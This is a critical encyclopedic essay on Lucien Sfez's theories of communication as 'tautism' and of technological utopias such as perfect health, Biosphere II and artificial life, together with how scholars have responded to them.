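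Sfez's remedy was interpretation, which he illustrated with the story of the golden calf. Moses stays on the mountain with the word of God while Aaron, whom Sfez called the first communication man in history, gives the impatient people an image to worship. Sfez did not simply take Moses's side, since a leader who refuses all images keeps his purity but has no influence. He thought the two need each other, and that the people need to keep commenting on both text and image, drawing on old memories and without reaching a final verdict. Pech Salvador objects that Sfez never sets out what such interpretation requires. The objection is fair, because conspiracy theorists also comment endlessly on images. In 2007 Sfez reduced the remedy to criticism, and complained that his Brazilian students had never learned to tolerate it.

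### The objection to "autism"

Sfez said he did not mean autism in the clinical sense, but he defined it as an illness of self-imprisonment, in which a person feels no need to communicate thoughts to others or adapt them to other people's. He applied this description to obsessive computer users. Debetto and Saldanha (2023), in *Transtorno do espectro autista e tautismo*, an essay in the Brazilian journal *Encontros Bibli*, object that this reinforces an outdated picture of autistic people as cut off from the world and incapable of reason. This picture comes from the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who in 1911 described autism as a symptom of schizophrenia. Specialists now recognise a spectrum of conditions, largely genetic in origin, with very different needs and abilities.

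Debetto and Saldanha's philosophical argument starts from Aristotle's principle of non-contradiction, that the same thing cannot both have and lack a property at the same time and in the same respect. Aristotle could not prove the principle without assuming it, so he asked anyone who denied it to say something with a definite meaning. Anyone who does so has already accepted the principle, and Aristotle compared anyone who refuses to a plant. Debetto and Saldanha follow the French philosopher Barbara Cassin, who reads this as making meaningful speech the condition of being human, which excludes people who do not speak or whose speech others cannot follow. Debetto and Saldanha argue that "tautism" repeats this exclusion by making the autistic person the symbol of a loss of reason and reality, and that others then dismiss what autistic people know.

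Some critics of Sfez call his argument about tautism coherent, important and relevant to disinformation today. They do not think him careless, since he used the definitions of his time. But they reject his idea that communication is coming to an end, because it assumes that people once shared a universal meaning. They also think the Frankenstein figure makes technology look autonomous and so reinforces what he was criticising.

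Many autistic people want to communicate and do, so Sfez's metaphor is inaccurate as well as insulting. This objection is enough without the argument from Aristotle, who was writing about an opponent in a debate who refuses to mean anything, not someone with a disability. Sfez did not rely on Aristotle for the word. He could have dropped the metaphor and lost little, since he also spoke of a "solipsistic" closure, which means the same thing without using a group of people as the illustration.

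### The *Dictionnaire critique* and his readers

Sfez complained that Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who treated communication as central to social life, had written about it without discussing artificial intelligence, cognitive science, biology or psychotherapy. He said that anyone who thought criticising the mass media exhausted the subject was mistaking a tree for the forest. The structure of the *Dictionnaire critique de la communication*, which Sfez edited, reflects this view, with more than 900 pages on theories before any field of application.

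In *Communication Criticism and Technological Power*, a review first published in 1995, Rüdiger (2008) finds the *Critique* hard to classify. Its subject is communication as an ideology and as the language of power in advanced technological society. It is not an analysis of the mass media, and although it discusses theories of communication at some length, its contribution lies elsewhere. Sierra calls the book visionary, but wonders in passing whether Sfez can defend self-critical exchange between people without a theory of the subject. The book appeared in Portuguese in 1994 and in Spanish in 1995, and found a lasting readership in Latin America. In the second half of 2007 Sfez travelled through ten Brazilian states and visited some fifteen graduate programmes in communication.

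Sfez was one of several critics of communication in France, and Durand puts him near the start of a line that includes Yves Winkin and Daniel Bougnoux. Winkin wrote in 2003 that a problem arises as soon as communication becomes the solution to everything, which is close to Sfez's starting point.

Philippe Breton's position was closer still to Sfez's. In *L'Utopie de la communication* (1992), he too explained the prestige of communication by the collapse of older beliefs, but he traced that prestige to the 1940s and to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who was responding to the barbarity of the Second World War. Breton's account is easier to check than Sfez's because he names people, texts and dates.

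Armand Mattelart worked as a historian. Hohlfeldt (1999), in *História das teorias da comunicação*, describes Mattelart's project as a history of the media, of the theories about them and of the processes of communication, with one volume built around war, technological progress and culture. Sfez was more interested in the forms of thought that all of these might share. Bernard Miège, who studied the cultural industries, had rejected Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer's idea of a single "culture industry". He found that the industries differ and that new technology creates openings as well as more commerce. The same objection applies to Sfez's idea of tautism, in which television, computers, therapy and cognitive science all do the same thing.

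Sfez contrasts most sharply with Dominique Wolton, who defended general-interest television in *Éloge du grand public* (1990). Wolton argued that people who watch the same programme separately know that many others are watching, and that this creates a loose but real bond between them. Sfez thought these households were in contact only with themselves. If colleagues argue the next morning about what they watched, that is some evidence for Wolton's view, unless they are only repeating what the presenter said.

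## Technological utopias and technology as fiction, from 1995

In 1990 Sfez began looking for the ideology that would replace communication. He expected one because he thought dominant ideas lose their force by succeeding. In his view, once everyone has the equipment, communication becomes ordinary and no longer inspires people. After two years he settled on the life sciences. He did his fieldwork in the United States, Japan and France and published the results as *La Santé parfaite* (Perfect Health, 1995), subtitled a critique of a new utopia.

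Sfez (1995) previewed the argument in English in *From the World of Communication to the Utopia of the Body*. He wrote that communication had turned the French Republic's promises of liberty, equality and fraternity into features of machines, and that biology was now turning them into features of the body.

| Republican value | In communication | In perfect health |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Access to information for all, transparency | Full knowledge of one's genes, purity |
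| Liberty | Interactivity | Intervention in one's own biology |
| Fraternity | Conviviality | Communion with Gaia, the living planet |

Sfez used Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* to contrast communication with genetics. The film ends with a handshake between the master of a gleaming "white" city and the leader of the "black" workers' world below. He took the handshake to represent the promise of communication, which mediates between people without changing them. The promise of genetics was to change the people themselves, so that everyone would become "white" and there would be nothing left to mediate.

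### Three projects

The book rests on three cases, which Sfez later retold in *Une nouvelle idée du sacré* (2005) with extracts from his travel diary. The first is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence human DNA. In laboratories from Boston to Los Alamos, he heard that science had found its Holy Grail, or was about to. Researchers spoke of "good" and "bad" genes, and some were looking for genes that make people violent, alcoholic or homeless. Sfez objected that this leaves out history and culture, and that a self-satisfied society would prefer a genetic explanation of homelessness to a social one. He was right about this. Geneticists have since found that such behaviour involves many variants, each with a tiny effect, as well as circumstances.

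Sfez was less fair to patients. An acquaintance in Berkeley, whom he calls Emily, had persuaded doctors to remove her healthy ovaries because her mother and aunt had had trouble with theirs. Sfez told her that no French surgeon would do this. He saw the operation as a fantasy of purifying oneself organ by organ, and when a medical congress recommended it for some families in December 1995, he took this as a sign that the utopia was advancing. But women with a harmful variant of the gene BRCA1 have a lifetime risk of ovarian cancer of around 40 per cent, early detection is unreliable, and the operation removes most of the risk. French doctors now recommend it to them too. A woman who accepts may want only to avoid one disease, rather than to have a perfect body.

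His question about insurance holds up better. He reported that American insurers refused to cover a child expected to have a genetic defect, or charged prohibitive prices, so that the mother had to end the pregnancy or pay for the child's care herself. He expected countries with public health insurance to face a similar question, whether everyone should pay for one couple's decision to have such a child.

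The second case is Biosphere II, a sealed glass structure in Oracle, in the Arizona desert. Its builders reproduced five of the planet's main environments inside it, with more than 3,000 plant species and some animals. Four men and four women lived there for two years on what they grew and raised. Sfez understood the project as an attempt to purify both the planet and the body, and to rehearse leaving for Mars. The inhabitants' cholesterol fell to very low levels and their health was excellent by medical criteria, but Sfez noted that they had gone hungry for two years to achieve this.

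For the third, Artificial Life, Sfez interviewed the computer scientist Christopher Langton at the Santa Fe Institute in October 1992. Langton's team created simulated creatures that ate, mated, fell ill and died. Langton called them our successors and said he could make them immortal. He expected self-organising machines within ten years, and already worried about whether people would have the right to kill them and how to punish them if they committed crimes. Sfez saw this as the extreme of the whole enterprise, because it purifies human beings by doing without their bodies. Langton's deadline passed without such machines. Sfez had treated the field's boldest spokesman as representative, although much of the field had the more modest purpose of using simulations to study how evolution or the flocking of birds works.

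### What makes a utopia "realised"

Sfez did not use "utopia" to mean something impossible. A realised utopia is an imagined perfect world that people have actually begun to build, and that keeps the marks of the stories it came from. From classical utopias such as Thomas More's and Étienne Cabet's, he drew five of these marks:

- an isolated place, usually an island;
- an all-powerful narrator;
- strict rules of hygiene, for the body and for morals;
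- technology that transforms things at once, often without explanation;
- a return to a pure origin.

Readers of European utopias knew that the places described were imaginary. Sfez thought that this changed in the United States, where he counted 160 technological utopias between 1883 and 1933, the best known being Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888). Their authors, many of them engineers or businessmen, presented their perfect world as the near future of a real country. Sfez drew on the historian Howard Segal's observation that these novels differed little from the plans and programmes of the same period, which made it easy to move from imagining such projects to building them.

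Biosphere II, with its glass walls, its diet and its dream of Eden, fits the five marks closely, but the genome project fits them badly. Sfez called the project's laboratories fortresses because of patent disputes, yet in 1996 the leaders of the public project agreed to release new sequences freely, within a day if possible. The narrator he identified, the community of scientists, is hardly all-powerful either, since other scientists contest its claims. The marks are also so loose that a monastery or a submarine would qualify as a realised utopia.

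The history of Biosphere II also makes the word "realised" questionable, because people built the utopia but it did not work as a sealed world. Sfez wrote that the sun was its only contact with the outside, but it drew power from a gas-fired plant next door. Microbes in the rich soil consumed so much oxygen that its level fell from about 21 to 14 per cent, and in January 1993 the managers had to pump more in. Sfez's analysis explains very well why people wanted to build Biosphere II, but it does not depend on whether the project worked.

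Sfez classed perfect health as partly an ideology but mainly a utopia. He took the two terms from the sociologist Karl Mannheim and said that Mannheim had treated them as opposites in 1929 but changed his mind thirty years later. Mannheim died in 1947, so that timing cannot be right.

By 2005 Sfez had added a third element, science fiction. His example was "Souls in Silicon", which Frederik Pohl and Hans Moravec published in the magazine *Omni* in 1993. Its hero, dying at 90 in about 2050, has his mind moved into a computer, refuses to retire at 100 and goes to work for NASA. Sfez thought such "utopian science fiction" joins a remote past to a remote future, neither of which anyone can check, and skips the present, where people could object. It also puts pictures before words, and people tend to believe what they have seen.

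Sfez condensed *La Santé parfaite* into a short book, *Le Rêve biotechnologique* (The Biotechnological Dream), for the popular series "Que sais-je ?". A presentation of his thesis in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for French doctors, includes the practical proposal that patients should become partners in their care to counterbalance technology, and that doctors should not see this as a loss of power.

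### Why fiction is not illusion

*Technique et idéologie* (2002) extends the argument from medicine to technology in general, and *La technique comme fiction* (Sfez, 2002) summarises it in ten pages. Sfez argued that technology enters society through plausible stories, and that people are attracted by the talk about an object, never by the object itself. These stories are fictions but not illusions, because they are part of reality. People act on them, and parts of them come true. His main example is progress.

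Sfez thought that most writers on technology hide the story in one of three ways. The first is *chosisme*, or treating discourse as a thing. A writer describes a series of machines, the description looks neutral, and "technology" then seems to exist and advance by itself. The second is determinism, in which each technology produces its own type of civilisation. Sfez cited the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, whose division of history into tribal, scribal and electronic ages had old precedents. He also quoted the American scholar James Carey, who found that people had already said about the telegraph everything they later said about computers and satellites. The third is fetishism, which takes a part for the whole: new technologies for all technology, and their market for the entire economy.

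Sfez unfairly used Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) as an example of technological determinism. He mocked the idea that IBM's punched cards were to blame for the Nazi camps, asking whether the railways had then caused the death trains. Black wrote that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM. He argued that the machines made it faster and more efficient, which is a claim about the technology's contribution that historians can examine.

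Sfez illustrated how plausibility works with a literary accident that the philosopher Jean-Marie Schaeffer had analysed. In 1977 the German writer Wolfgang Hildesheimer published a successful biography of Mozart. In 1981 he published another, of Sir Andrew Marbot, an English theorist of art who never existed. According to the book, Marbot had known Goethe, Byron and Schopenhauer, had an affair with his own mother and disappeared in 1830. It also reproduced a drawing of him, presented as the work of Delacroix. Some German critics congratulated Hildesheimer on rescuing a fascinating figure from oblivion, though checking the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have suggested that Marbot was not real.

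Sfez concluded that the opposite of the plausible is the "too similar", not the implausible. A fiction has to be close enough to reality to be credible, but far enough away for readers to know they are in another world. *Marbot* came too close to reality and stopped working as fiction. He argued that the same happens with histories of technology, because the objects they describe are on our desks. We can close a book about the kings of France and go back to our business, whereas a history of computing seems to show us where we are and what must come next.

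The comparison is clever, but the critics were probably misled because Hildesheimer's book was labelled a biography and he was already known as a biographer, not because it resembled one. Plenty of novels imitate biographies just as closely and fool nobody, because their covers identify them as novels. Schaeffer's own list of causes begins with the author's situation and the signals around the text. If that is right, the remedy for technological stories is less mysterious than Sfez made it: whoever tells one should say which parts exist, which are forecasts and who is paying.

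He also found that fiction and invention both present a possible world with its own coherence, and that both depend on what people of a given time and place can believe. Historians know of mills and machines that were feasible in one country and unthinkable in another, or that were invented but never adopted.

An invention also has to work. The American company Theranos raised more than 700 million dollars by promising to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood. The story was coherent and suited the beliefs of its time, and investors and a large pharmacy chain acted on it. Sfez's theory explains all of this better than most economics does, but it does not explain why the company collapsed, which was because the machine could not do the tests.

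### Technicians, investors and advertisers

In the central chapters of *Technique et idéologie*, Sfez asked whether technology's stories could found political institutions. He described technology and politics as being in a "morganatic marriage", a union between unequal ranks, in which technology is both servant and mistress. Politics used to set the ends and technology the means, but he thought the roles had been reversed.

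In a 2006 review of the book for a Spanish sociology journal, Jesús Romero Moñivas describes the three groups that Sfez thought produced technology's images. Technicians produce scattered images because they think about objects and technical problems and have no common vision. Investors and industrialists do look at society, but they alternate between utopian promises and hard talk about competition, which cancel each other out. Advertisers succeed best. They borrow ideas from sociologists and anthropologists, and talk about freedom, conviviality, love and nature instead of machinery. Their images are coherent enough to give technology a meaning, and Sfez credited them with a "power of insemination" over society.

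Sfez denied that technology's stories could be instituting fictions, that is, stories able to found political institutions. The social contract is one such fiction, since nobody ever signed it but people wrote constitutions as if they had. Primitive communism, the supposed original society without property, was another. Each fused many images into one, a process Sfez had called the symbolic operation. Technology's stories produce many images but do not fuse them in this way, at least for now. One obstacle is that technology is presented as neutral and outside politics, so it can hardly serve as the basis for founding a state.

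This is the most interesting conclusion in the book, and a surprising one from someone who had called communication totalitarian. Its weakness is that Sfez compared advertising with the best political theory of three centuries. Advertisers want to sell telephones, so their failure to found a new political order is little evidence of what engineers or political movements might do with the same images. Saint-Simon, whom Sfez discussed at length elsewhere, based a plan for a whole society on the pump, the steam engine and the circulation of the blood, and his followers went on to promote railways and banks.

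### The missing artefact

Romero Moñivas values the book for exposing stories that are plausible but often untrue, though he does not find it especially innovative. Scholars in Germany and the United States had long treated technology as contingent and full of narrative. He objects that none of them stopped studying the artefact as a result, and that an object can structure what people do without determining it.

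The millennium bug shows what Sfez lost by leaving the technical object out of his analysis. He called the bug an imaginary breakdown that revealed how much people love technology. The panic was excessive, but many programs did store years as two digits, and programmers spent several years correcting them. Determining whether 1 January 2000 passed quietly because the danger was small or because of those corrections requires studying the machines rather than the discourse about them.

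The other objection concerns determinism, the claim that technology drives society. Sfez held that nobody can prove or refute this claim. He called such questions undecidable and thought they allow only ideological answers, which come from desires and world views. Romero Moñivas replies that sociologists and historians cannot set the problem aside, because anyone who studies social change has to ask what part technology played in it.

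Sfez has a point about the general thesis that technology drives history, since no one can rerun the nineteenth century without the steam engine and a determined believer can explain away any counterexample. But narrower claims can be tested. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities that acquired a printing press before 1500 grew considerably faster over the following century than similar cities that did not. His finding doesn't settle the general thesis, but it is evidence about one effect of one technology, and another scholar could overturn it. Sfez partly admitted that such work is possible when he exempted serious historians such as Elizabeth Eisenstein, who wrote about printing, from his criticism. And if only ideological answers are possible, as he held, his own contempt for determinists is ideological too, and he had no right to call their view an error.

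### The "new economy" and the platforms

In 2002 Sfez dismissed the internet as a clever *bidouillage* (bodge) that connected the computer to the telephone, and soon to the television, using technologies from the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that there was no "new economy" and there were no new technologies, and that "new economy" simply sounded better than "market for computers, telephones and televisions".

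The dismissal was well timed, since the Nasdaq, the American stock exchange where most internet firms were listed, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. But it failed as a forecast. By the end of 2020 the five most valuable companies on American exchanges were Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook, three of which had begun as internet businesses. The argument was poor in any case, since most inventions combine older ones, as Gutenberg's printing press did.

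Sfez had relied on the economist Bernard Paulré, whom he credited with totally dismantling the economic claims. Twenty years later, in the hundredth issue of Quaderni, Paulré wrote that platform companies were a new form of firm. He thought neither standard microeconomics nor the organisation theory of Simon, Cyert and March could describe them, because in both, a firm is separate from the environment it deals with. On a platform, it is hard to say whether the sellers, drivers or people posting messages are inside or outside the firm.

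Part of Sfez's criticism still holds. He had objected to the idea that the new economy would pull the old one along and eventually replace it, and it has not done so. Amazon needs warehouses, vans and drivers. But he was wrong to infer that nothing important had changed, a mistake that follows from his method. A critic who looks only at the advertising for the internet will see that it is exaggerated but may miss what the network allows a company to do.

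### Virtual worlds

About seven years later, Sfez took the internet much more seriously. In the last part of his essay on contemporary multirationalities, he treated virtual worlds as a separate universe, as real as the everyday one but with different laws. Monorationality should have no place there, because information in a network travels in every direction at once rather than in a single line from conception to execution. Users discover their goal along the way. Value lies more in the number of links someone might follow than in results already obtained. A work is normal simply if it suits the space it appears in, so internet art made with the network's own tools is normal there, while a static gallery of paintings is not.

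Sfez found that monorationality had returned. He described the network as a building with two floors. On the upper floor, which users see, everything is efficient and familiar: companies fight for profit, engineers set standards, and players of online games earn real dollars. The other rationality works blindly in the basement, unknown to the people upstairs. He thought this separation was deliberate. Earlier in the essay, he had found the same return in the 2008 financial crisis.

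This was a perceptive description of what happened to the web, but the underlying technology is more conventional than Sfez believed. Programs execute instructions in order, and the protocols that split a message into packets also put them back in sequence at the other end. Google had ranked pages by their links since 1998 and sold advertising beside the results, so links, which Sfez placed outside classical economics, were already the basis of one of the most profitable businesses in the world.

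### Responses after his death

In *Le désir technologique de Dieu*, Sfez's former doctoral student Pierre Musso (2020) credits him with showing that technology cannot institute anything. Technology has a functional side and a fictional side, but cannot create symbols by itself. The company that uses it can institute, however, and industry "institutes" technology. Musso sees Silicon Valley as the home of a "technical-mystical ideology" that descends from cybernetics and that the New Age revived.

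This resolves the problem that the platforms posed for the theory. Facebook has written rules of speech for billions of people and set up an oversight board, which began hearing appeals against its decisions in 2020. This looks like an institution. But when Facebook announced its own currency in 2019, governments resisted and the project failed. Companies can apparently found institutions where states leave them room, but this is still much less than the social contract achieved.

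Taïeb (2020) revisits the earlier book in *Transhumanisme et santé parfaite*. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Taïeb agrees that their writings on medicine belong to what Sfez called perfect health, but he sees in them a realistic, or at least reasonable, utopia in which technology serves care. He thinks French critics have been too uniformly hostile. In his view, people who refuse a bodily fate they find unacceptable are looking after themselves and seeking a "biological happiness". His reading fits Emily's case better than Sfez's does, though it fits Langton's immortal creatures less well. Anyone defending medical transhumanism also has to say where treatment ends and the pursuit of perfection begins.

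Taïeb and Candel deny that Sfez was a technophobe. They recall that he worried instead that old references and all-embracing stories weighed so heavily on his contemporaries that they could no longer imagine real reform. His texts mostly support their denial. He ridiculed both prophets of computer apocalypse and salesmen, since both assume that everything depends on the machine, and in 1995 he wrote that he wanted to understand the utopia of the body, not to justify or destroy it. But because of his tone, someone who read only the pages on purification and successor races might think that he disliked the technology as well as the stories.
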